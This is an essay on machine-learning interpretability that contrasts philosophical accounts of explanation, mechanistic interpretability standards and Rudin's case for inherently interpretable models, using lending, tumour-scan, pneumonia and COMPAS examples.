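# Which explanations of machine-learning models are acceptable, and do disentangled representations make models more interpretable?

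## What is there to explain about a model whose every number is known?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to data. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a decision. The best-known models, neural networks, contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and people often call them black boxes.

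"Black box" is a little odd as a name for a neural network, because its owner can read the code that trained it, print every adjustable number and record every intermediate value it computes. Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers "glass box" in Harvard Gazette's *'A beautiful puzzle'*: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) described the same puzzle from the builders' side in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students come to understand those lines in a course. Training then sets millions of numbers in the network. Anyone can inspect these numbers, but the two researchers said that neither they nor anyone they knew felt able to explain how the trained network decides that an image shows a cat. Developers of far larger systems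 have since admitted the same. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work, and that this concern is justified.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute much of the difficulty of understanding such a model to the length of its description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list of rules for Go, and a network that plays Go well reflects the game's complexity. Length is only part of the difficulty, though, because even a network of two units can be hard to understand.

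### One rule, two models

Suppose a lender approves an application whenever the applicant's income is larger than their debt. A linear model can express this rule directly:

score = income − debt

The lender approves if the score is above zero. The multipliers, here +1 for income and −1 for debt, are the model's weights. A small neural network can reach the same score by a detour:

A = max(0, 2 × income + debt)

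B = max(0, income + debt)

score = 2A − 3B

A and B are units, which many authors call neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function, here a ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) describes networks of any size in the same way, with the outputs of one layer of units becoming the inputs of the next, up to the final answer. A unit's value for a particular input is its activation. Together, the activations make up the network's representation of that input, the pattern of internal values on which its later steps depend.

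| Income | Debt | Linear score | Unit A | Unit B | Network score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | 11 | 8 | −2 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 13 | 7 | 5 |

The two models agree on every applicant, because 2(2 × income + debt) − 3(income + debt) equals income − debt, and incomes and debts are never negative. But neither unit represents income, debt, or the difference between them. B is 8 both for an applicant who gets the loan and for one who does not.

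A network with different weights can make the same decision for every applicant as the one with A and B. Suppose one unit, C, computes max(0, income − debt), another, D, computes max(0, debt − income), and the score is C − D. C is then the applicant's surplus and D the shortfall.

In this example, one line of algebra reveals the rule. In a large network, the floor at zero constantly sets different units to zero for different inputs, so a formula that holds for one input fails for another.

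Nobody picks the weights of a real network by hand, either. Training starts from random weights and, in the simplest case, a set of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the new value of a single weight as the old value minus a small constant (the learning rate) times the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. That slope depends on the current values of the other weights. The loss in the lending example depends only on the score, so it does not favour the readable C and D over the unreadable A and B. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), developers design the rules of training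 but not the specific behaviour that emerges.

Units in real networks can be stranger than A and B. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It calls such units polysemantic. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

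Researchers are again disputing how common polysemantic units are. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*, argued that the cat-and-car unit simply responds to pointed shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the units in GPT-2 XL, an old language model. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that his preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is near 90%. That figure is a share of "neuron poles", which seems to mean that he counts a unit's positive and negative responses separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that Cammarata defines a single meaning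 too loosely. The percentages deserve little weight until the promised technical paper appears. Both sides have access to the activations but disagree about what would count as having explained a unit.

### Four things one may want explained

People also misunderstand each other because they want different things explained. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) attributes much of the confusion in the field to an unclear explanandum, the thing to be explained.

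A medical case shows how much the candidates can differ. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts an example from Rich Caruana and colleagues, in which a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others. Patients with asthma had died less often in the hospital records because doctors treated them more aggressively.

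A doctor may want to know the reason for **a single output**, such as a patient's low score. Part of the reason is that the patient has asthma. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this kind of explanation local and writes it e(f(x)), an explanation of what the model f does with one input x.

Whoever has to approve the model for use will care more about its general behaviour. An explanation of that behaviour is a global explanation, which the survey writes as e(f). *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the real object of explanation to be how a network uses regularities in its training data to handle new inputs. A correct local explanation can leave this unexplained. Lipton's later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* imagines training images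 in which the only orange objects are basketballs. "It is orange" is then a true explanation of why the classifier correctly labels one photograph a basketball, but the same general rule would also label a pumpkin a basketball.

An engineer may ask **why training produced this model**. In the pneumonia case, the hospital records give a rough answer. For neural networks an answer is much harder to find, and Stein and Raidl call this difficulty learning opacity, to distinguish it from the opacity of predictions. They cite experiments from 2010 and 2015 in which researchers changed only the parameters of the distribution from which they drew the initial weights. In one experiment, a network trained successfully with one setting but failed to converge with another. In the other, the choice of setting made a difference of up to 12% in test error. An engineer with the code, data and settings has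 a fully accurate account of the training process, since she can run it again, but she still cannot foresee, even roughly, what a change to the starting weights will do.

This is mostly compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's view that training is the part people understand best. They mean that the training procedure is short and teachable, and that someone who knows it can build variants for new problems, while Stein and Raidl mean that knowing the procedure does not let anyone predict what it will produce. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) adds that a description of a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm is compact only if it leaves out the dataset, which is where most of the content comes from.

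*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) formally separates three procedures. A training procedure turns settings and data into a model, a prediction procedure turns the model and an input into an output, and an explanation procedure turns the model, input and output into an explanation. The explanation procedure takes the finished model as given, so its explanations may well leave out how the model was trained.

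Finally, a medical researcher may care about **the part of the world the model has learned about**. Asthma does not protect people against pneumonia, but a perfect account of the model would not by itself reveal this. Duede distinguishes model-directed interpretation, which explains how a model arrives at its outputs, from world-directed interpretation, which uses the model to learn about its subject. He complains that researchers treat findings about the first as findings about the second. For example, one network predicts the formation enthalpy of materials, the heat absorbed or released when a compound forms. The activations in its first layer grouped the chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned essential domain knowledge. Duede thinks the word "representation" encourages this step. In AI and neuroscience it usually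 means an internal pattern that affects behaviour, while philosophers of science use it for something that corresponds to a part of the world. Evidence that a network has the first kind of representation is not by itself evidence that it has the second. The asthma case supports this warning, even for readers who do not share all of Duede's scepticism about networks.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

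By 2016, researchers regularly described models as interpretable without defining the word. Lipton surveyed this literature, concluded that the word covered several distinct ideas, and sorted them into two families. The first, transparency, concerns how a model works, and the second, post-hoc explanation, concerns what else people can learn from the model after training, without changing it.

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. The strictest, *simulatability*, applies to the whole model and requires that a person can work through every calculation from the input and weights to the output in reasonable time. Both lending models pass easily. *Decomposability* applies to the parts and requires that each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The linear score and the network with C and D pass, but the network with A and B fails. *Algorithmic transparency* applies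 to the training method. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such understanding of how neural networks train, and Stein and Raidl cite him as an early source on learning opacity.

Post-hoc explanations come in several forms. A second model may put the first one's decisions into words. Visualisations may show which images activate a unit, or which inputs lie close together in a representation. Local methods describe what the output depends on near one input. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels that would most influence the output if altered, although moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Explanation by example points to similar cases. For instance, the model classes a tumour as malignant because, by the model's internal measure, it resembles certain other tumours.

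Post-hoc explanation lets developers keep their most accurate model and explain it afterwards. Lipton observes that people are also interpretable only in this way, since nobody can trace each step of the processing in another person's brain. But an explanation may be plausible and wrong. He describes a system in which one model played a game and another learned to produce the explanations that human players had given for their moves. The second model's explanations could sound right without describing how the first made its decisions. The magazine version of his paper adds that work on verbal and visual explanations lacked any rigorous standard of correctness, and that researchers sometimes asked people which explanation they preferred instead. Lipton asks for evidence that a post-hoc method achieves a stated aim, while the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects such methods for high-stakes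 decisions.

Lipton also disputes the belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. He accepts it for algorithmic transparency, but simulatability depends on a model's size. A person can work through the six weights of the lending network but can't hold a linear score with ten thousand inputs in mind. Very long rule lists and very deep decision trees are also too large to simulate.

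Decomposability fails for a reason unrelated to size. People can interpret a weight only if they know what it multiplies. Many linear models use anonymous or heavily engineered inputs, and they often need such inputs to match the accuracy of a neural network that uses nearly raw data. Even when the inputs are familiar, the weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. If frail people get vaccinated more often and also fall ill more often, a model without information on frailty may make the vaccine look harmful. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton writes that a linear model is interpretable in the sense of being simple and perhaps in the sense of offering verbal explanations, but "decidedly not" in the sense of explaining the real-world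 dynamics on which it depends.

The same argument applies inside a network. The last step of the lending network, 2A − 3B, is itself a simple linear model, but it explains nothing to a person who does not know what A and B are. Replacing them with C and D makes the step readable. A disentangled representation, in which separate parts correspond to separate properties of the data, is appealing because it would make the inside of a model decomposable.

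Whether disentangled representations make models more interpretable depends on three questions. Which explanations of a model are acceptable, and for what purpose? Do disentangled representations supply such explanations, or only tidier variables? And what can we learn from neuroscience, where researchers have long tried to explain a network they did not build? Lillicrap and Kording expect the brain to be much harder to explain, since researchers have all the information about an artificial network and can run any experiment on it.

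## What makes an explanation of a model acceptable?

Suppose a hospital runs a scan through an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes. The network returns 0.83 for "tumour" and 0.17 for "no tumour", so the software prints "tumour". The radiologist asks why. An engineer could give her a printout of every calculation, the scan with the most influential pixels marked in red, a diagram of the network's units that respond to ragged edges, or the classifier's record on earlier patients. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about which of these are acceptable, partly because they disagree about what an explanation is.

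### Four accounts from the philosophy of science

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) deny that a model becomes harder to explain as it becomes more accurate. Many researchers assume that it does, since hard problems call for complicated models. Philosophers of science have worked on explanation since the 1940s, and Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher think that four of the best-known accounts apply to neural networks just as they apply to magnets or cells.

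In the *deductive-nomological* account, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, an explanation is a valid deduction from true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature or something like one. For example, a steel ball rolled across the table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and somebody had brought a magnet close. For the scan, the label "tumour" follows deductively from the pixel values, the network's architecture and weights, and the rule that the network picks the class with the highest score.

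Whether a network's weights resemble a law is debatable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe general laws as "for all" statements that are true, and not by accident. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law by this definition, whereas "All members of the school board are bald" would be true only by accident. The weights seem accidental too, because another training run could have produced different ones. But once training is over, they determine what the network would do with any scan, including scans it will never receive, and accidental truths do not support such predictions. The deduction therefore explains why this particular network produces the label, but contains no general principle about networks.

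Hempel's later *inductive-statistical* account covers explanations whose premises only make the conclusion probable. A mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises the risk of breast cancer, so it can help explain why a patient has the disease. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain a classifier's accuracy. Their example is a network that rates breast density, trained on 41,479 mammograms and tested on 8,977 others. It agreed with experts on 77% of the test images when sorting them into four categories, and on 87% when only separating dense tissue from the rest. In a clinic the figures were 90% and 94%. The training procedure and the data make such agreement likely, but they do not explain why the network gave a particular mammogram its label.

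The other two accounts are causal. In Wesley Salmon's *causal-mechanical* account, from 1984, we explain an event by its place in the causal structure of the world, as when two sound waves meet and cancel each other out. In the classifier, the operations of each layer are causal processes, and the signals between units are interactions. The *new mechanists*, philosophers whose best-known paper appeared in 2000, look for the entities and activities that regularly produce a phenomenon, with no gaps in the process, as biologists do when they explain protein synthesis. For the scan, the entities are units and layers, the activities are their calculations, and the process runs from the pixels to the label. The explanation could continue down to the transistors, but a mechanistic explanation may stop at whatever level researchers in the field treat as unproblematic.

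None of the four accounts limits how long an explanation can be. Replacing the law about magnets with several more detailed laws about force and motion makes the deduction longer, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that complexity makes a phenomenon harder to understand but never less explainable. Understanding requires both an explanation and a person who grasps it, and an engineer may grasp one that a radiologist does not.

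This is correct, but it makes explanations very easy to produce. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, an earlier paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, calls the printout of every calculation the "straightforward explanation". Every network has one for every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input leads to the output. The paper argues that this is not usually a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The engineer with the printout therefore has an explanation, but it does not help the radiologist.

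### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues reserve the word "interpretation" for turning an explanation that somebody finds hard to understand into a more understandable one. They sort interpretations in three ways.

A *partial* interpretation keeps the explanandum but changes the premises or the reasoning, as when someone finds a shorter proof that the network must print "tumour". A *total* interpretation changes every part, including the explanandum. Suppose the engineer's explanation uses a variable *v* throughout, and further study of the model shows that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the scan. Replacing *v* with that description changes even the conclusion, which is now about white tissue. A disentangled representation ought to make this substitution easy, since each variable would already correspond to one property.

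Interpretations can also be *local* or *global* relative to the original explanation. A local interpretation covers only some of the cases that the original explanation covered. For example, if a network has learned to output the absolute value of any number, "the output equals the input" is a complete and simpler explanation for positive inputs. Similarly, the radiologist may care about a single scan, and a map of the pixels that most affect its label is a local interpretation.

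Finally, the new explanation may be an *approximation* of the old one or *isomorphic* to it, with the same structure in another form. A decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, can approximate the classifier, but in practice the trees for useful networks are very large. Isomorphism does not guarantee understanding either, since a person who understands an English sentence may not understand its exact translation into another language.

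### The mechanist standard

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) set a standard that a map of influential pixels would not meet. They describe most research on explainable AI as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each to a kind of user and situation. One method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which features mattered for one prediction. Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have had to differ for the decision to change. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful and that LIME has helped people judge which of two classifiers is better. But neither method shows how the network gets from the pixels to the label, so neither lets us predict how the network will handle unfamiliar scans.

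Kästner and Crook want researchers to work out the network's functional organisation, meaning which components do what and how they work together. A component may be one unit, a circuit of connected units, or a pattern spread over many units. Researchers would find components as biologists do, by dividing the system into functions, locating each function and then manipulating the parts. In the tumour classifier, one group of units might respond to ragged edges and another to dense tissue, while later units combine the two. If so, suppressing the first group should lower the tumour score on scans with ragged edges and leave most other scans' scores unchanged. Kästner and Crook admit that this can take much more time and labour than using a ready-made method.

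They also warn against confusing this with global explanation. Researchers usually class a plot of average tumour score against scan brightness as global. Such a plot describes the model's general behaviour but doesn't show how the parts of the network produce it.

One example is CLIP, a model from 2021 that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A pixel map would have highlighted the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found units inside the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and these units make the mistake easy to explain and predict.

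*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* turns the mechanist standard into four requirements. An explanation must be *model-level*, covering the network but not the software around it, such as the program that turns a score of 0.83 into a printed word. It must be *ontic*, referring to things that exist in the model. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, giving a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect. It must also be *falsifiable*, so that some possible observation would count against it. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" is ontic but not causal-mechanistic, because it gives no steps. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" does give steps, but it fails the ontic requirement because the aether does not exist.

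These requirements define a field without ranking it above others. The classifier's record on past patients does not meet them because it is statistical, but *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* does not rule out that other kinds of explanation may be useful.

The paper also separates two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it leads to the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's actual ones. For example, someone might explain the decisions of the lending network with units A and B by saying that one unit computes the applicant's surplus and the other the shortfall. This explanation always gives the correct outputs, but it is not explanatorily faithful. For an income of 5 and a debt of 3, it gives the correct score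 of 2 but predicts activations of 2 and 0, while the real ones are 13 and 8.

Matching numbers layer by layer would not establish what the numbers represent. To address this, the paper borrows three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent ragged edges only if they carry information about ragged edges, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent an edge. An experimenter can test the second condition by removing the information, which should make the classifier worse at its task. She can test the third by copying the relevant activations from a scan with a ragged edge into the model while it processes a scan with a smooth one. This should make the model more likely to treat the smooth edge as ragged.

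All this rests on the belief that a network which handles new data well contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. The paper defends this belief with an argument philosophers use for the truth of scientific theories. If a network's internal structure had nothing to do with the structure of the world, its success on new cases would be a miracle. The argument has some force, but not enough to establish the paper's claim. A model can predict deaths in hospital records well by picking up that doctors treat asthma patients aggressively. Its success shows that it has found some regularity, but not which one. The paper also claims that the explanation inside the network is unique. Good predictions are weak evidence for that, since several accounts of one network may fit the same tests.

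### What makes one mechanistic explanation better than another

Two explanations can meet the four requirements and still differ in quality. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect "explanatory virtues" from several traditions in the philosophy of science. By this term they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true, other things being equal.

| Virtue | What it measures |
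|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the explanation makes the data that it was meant to fit |
| Precision | How sharply it narrows down the possible observations |
| Prior | How probable it is given background knowledge |
| Descriptiveness, power | How well it accounts for single observations, in the actual data (descriptiveness) or in expectation (power) |
| Co-explanation, unification | How much it adds by connecting observations, in the actual data (co-explanation) or in expectation (unification) |
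| Consistency | Freedom from contradiction |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | How probable it makes data that arrive later |
| Falsifiability | Whether its predictions could fail |
| Hardness to vary | Whether small changes make it worse |
| Lawfulness | Whether it appeals to general principles about networks |

Co-explanation needs an example. Suppose the classifier labels two scans "tumour". One explanation treats the labels as independent coin tosses, so each has a probability of 1/2 and the pair has a probability of 1/4. According to another, both scans come from a machine that leaves a mark, and the mark triggers the label either on all of the machine's scans or on none, with equal chances. Each label again has a probability of 1/2, but so does the pair. The measure of co-explanation is

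log [ P(both labels) / (P(first label) × P(second label)) ]

which is 0 for the coin tosses and log 2 for the mark. The two explanations do equally well on each scan alone, and only the second connects them.

An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity. Adding "except on Tuesdays" to "The classifier responds to ragged edges" makes the explanation more complex, so the exception is justified only if it increases log(accuracy) by more than it increases complexity.

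Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard simplicity, hardness to vary and fruitfulness as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. They then rate several methods. Clustering similar inputs or activations gives a simplified, testable picture but no mechanism. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, may be too easy to vary, because researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuit studies do well at identifying causes and making falsifiable claims, but they usually treat one circuit at a time and seldom lead to general laws.

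The method they find most promising, *compact proofs*, turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee. A program takes the model's weights and the explanation, and returns a minimum accuracy that the model is certain to reach. Running the tumour classifier on every possible scan would give its exact accuracy, but would take far too long. If the explanation correctly identifies calculations that hardly matter, the proof can skip them, though the guaranteed minimum will be somewhat lower. A good explanation allows a short proof whose guarantee is still close to the model's true accuracy. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models, so the method remains an ideal for a hospital's classifier.

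Simplicity is probably not a sign of truth here. Physicists may have grounds to expect simple laws, but the lending network's training did not favour readable units. "Income minus debt" is the simplest account of that network and describes its outputs perfectly, yet neither unit computes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can reply that simplicity only counts when other things are equal, and that the simple account is less accurate once the data include activations. In that case, we find the true explanation mostly by checking accounts against the activations, and simplicity mainly helps the reader.

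### Which parts should an explanation mention?

A mechanistic explanation has to divide the network into parts, but the obvious parts, such as single units, often have no clear function. Researchers therefore look for other divisions, and some write as if a network had true components to discover. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, call this the assumption of the One True Decomposition and see no good reason for it.

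Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the right level. A neuroscientist can treat the firing of a neuron as a basic step, or explain it by the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane. The level that matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. A radiologist may want to explain the tumour classifier using parts such as "ragged edge", while an engineer adapting the classifier to a new scanner needs finer parts that respond to the scanner's noise. Sparse autoencoders yield coarser or finer parts depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues say this looks like a failure only to people who expect one correct answer.

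They are right about levels, but their argument does not make every division of the network equally good. The engineer can choose how finely to divide the network, but not how the score changes when she switches off one of the parts.

It is also hard to say what a part of a model represents. Williams and colleagues complain that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for a property of the input, such as a curve. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Researchers can agree on the vehicle and still dispute the content. A unit that is active whenever a scan shows a tumour may represent tumours, or it may represent the bright, uneven patches that tumours usually leave. The dispute over whether one unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats and cars or simply to pointed shapes is partly about content. More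 recordings will settle some of these disputes, but researchers first need a view about what determines the content: the inputs that activate the unit, its effects on the output, or its relations to other units.

Philosophers have changed some experiments. Early studies trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, and reported that they could find what a language model "believes". Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes did not generalise well, and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets and intervened on the activations to check. In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald made a similar correction to research on whether language models can introspect. According to Williams and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald distinguished a model's detecting a change to its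 internal state from its identifying the new content, and found evidence only that models detect the change.

### For whom, and for what?

If even the choice of parts depends on someone's goals, one might judge explanations by those goals alone. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Andrés Páez argued that traditional explanations of opaque models are impossible and that researchers should aim directly at understanding. He thinks people can gain it from simpler models that show roughly how a network works, or from post-hoc accounts of single decisions. Rune Nyrup and Diana Robinson took a related position on medical AI in *Explanatory Pragmatism* (2022), holding that whether a model is explainable depends on the context, the audience and the purpose.

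In the hospital, the patient must decide about surgery, the radiologist must decide whether to overrule the classifier, and the engineer wants to know whether the classifier will work on a new scanner. One explanation is unlikely to serve all three. The mechanists largely accept this. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that the ideal explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. For instance, someone who needs a guarantee of safety needs more precision than someone who only wants to steer the model roughly.

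Erasmus and colleagues object to making understanding part of the definition of explanation, because people often have an explanation before they understand it, and learning would be hard to describe otherwise. The dispute is partly about words, since what a pragmatist calls a good explanation is close to what Erasmus and colleagues call a successful interpretation. The more important question is whether usefulness can make up for falsehood. Suppose the classifier reacted to a mark left by the scanner, but the software's message to the patient is that it "saw a ragged edge". This explanation works well if the purpose is to reassure her, but badly for a radiologist who has to catch the classifier's mistakes. The pragmatic standard is therefore only as demanding as the purpose behind it, and somebody has to defend that purpose.

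Once an explanation has a purpose, researchers can test whether it serves that purpose. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation. An *application-grounded* evaluation tests the explanation with real users doing their real task. For example, researchers could count radiologists' diagnostic errors with and without the explanation. A *human-grounded* evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation, so students could take part instead of radiologists. A *functionally grounded* evaluation uses no people and relies on a formal proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree.

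Evaluations that use proxies or simplified tasks rest on assumptions that testing people on the real task does not need. Using shallow trees as a proxy for interpretability makes sense only if people understand them better than deep ones. People may also be able to predict a classifier's output without becoming any better at diagnosis. Numerical scores for how well a representation separates generative factors are functionally grounded too, so a high score alone does not mean that anyone understands the model.

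The standards give conflicting verdicts on several answers to the radiologist's question:

| Answer | Erasmus and colleagues | Mechanist standard | Pragmatic standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printout of every calculation | An explanation, though hard to understand | Correct, but a poor explanation | Useless to the radiologist |
| Record on past patients and details of training | Explains the accuracy, not this label | Not mechanistic | May be enough for a hospital that is choosing a product |
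| Map of influential pixels | A local, approximate interpretation | Leaves out how the network uses the pixels | Acceptable if it improves diagnoses |
| Tested diagram of the parts and their roles | An explanation | Acceptable | Good for the engineer, perhaps not for the patient |
| False but reassuring story | Not an explanation | Unacceptable | Depends on the purpose |

### Is interpretability the right aim?

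In *Against Interpretability* (2019), the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property of a model captures what they mean. She adds that interpretability is often only a means to an end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People who describe their problem as a lack of interpretability may therefore overlook other solutions. For example, a hospital can justify relying on a classifier by comparing its labels with biopsies, and test for discrimination by comparing error rates between groups of patients, without looking inside the model.

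Erasmus and colleagues agree that other solutions exist, but they do not think this is a reason to give up on defining interpretation, and they offer their own definition. It is clear about everything except what makes one explanation more understandable than another. They leave that to a separate theory of understanding and concede that, without one, nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded. This narrows Krishnan's first complaint but does not remove it. A hospital could fill the gap by naming a user and a task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend, but it would then be measuring how well the task goes, which is close to what Krishnan wanted.

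Kästner and Crook have a better reply to her second point. They accept that testing is one way to make a system safe, but say that exhaustive testing is usually impossible. Even a scan of 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels can take 2^10,000 forms. They also say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed CLIP's tendency to be misled by written labels. That is plausible, but the decisive evidence came from a test with an apple and a piece of paper, which anyone who thought of it could have run without knowing the model's weights.

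The pneumonia model raises the same problem. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals could have made its mistake look correct, because the asthma patients in those records had also received the extra care. A doctor could have exposed the mistake by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, but she would have needed a reason to try asthma. Krishnan's alternatives work for dangers that people can name in advance. For other dangers, somebody has to work out what to test, and looking inside the model can help with that even if the explanation is incomplete.

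## Must an explanation describe the model's own computation?

An explanation can be incomplete without being false or misleading. For example, "the score does not depend on the applicant's age" may be true of a lending model, though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. Many post-hoc explanations instead describe a simpler model that works differently from the original. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this makes them unfit for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment.

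Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the behaviour of the first. If it matched the first model on every input, people could use it instead. So as long as anyone still needs the first model, the explanation must be wrong about some inputs, and users generally do not know which. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, a judge who cannot tell whether a defendant's case is in the other 10% can trust neither the explanation nor the model. Rudin concludes that people should make high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models, whose own calculations serve as the explanation. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) takes the same position and adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks, such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements.

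The step about the 10% is weaker than it looks, because the judge can run both models on the defendant in front of her and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. But she cannot learn from this whether two models that agree compute their outputs in the same way. Rudin discusses this second error too, and considers it more important than a difference in outputs. The lender in the earlier example could, as Rudin says, replace the network with "income minus debt", but the formula would not describe what units A and B computed.

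### A secret score and a three-rule list

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this does not follow, because age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data and COMPAS does not seem to be linear. If the score depends on age along a curve, a linear model cannot fully adjust for age, and race may partly predict what is left over even if COMPAS never uses race.

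Her alternative comes from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS took less than a minute to find the best list:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
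2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, the list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries independently, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. A judge can also see that the list doesn't account for how serious the current charge is. COMPAS doesn't either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

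This comparison is good evidence against using secret formulas, but much weaker evidence against using neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a few rules can replace a network that is too complicated to follow.

### The price in accuracy

Rudin suggests that governments ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would only require sellers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The effect of either rule would depend on how often equally accurate interpretable models exist.

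Most of Rudin's evidence concerns tabular data, in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well, and one won a prize. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the results and correcting the data improved the predictions significantly.

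Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to look for a simple model that is accurate. The *Rashomon set* for a dataset is the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. Several models usually fit limited data about equally well, so this set may be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. The argument doesn't prove that such a model exists, and Rudin presents it as a theory that would need to hold.

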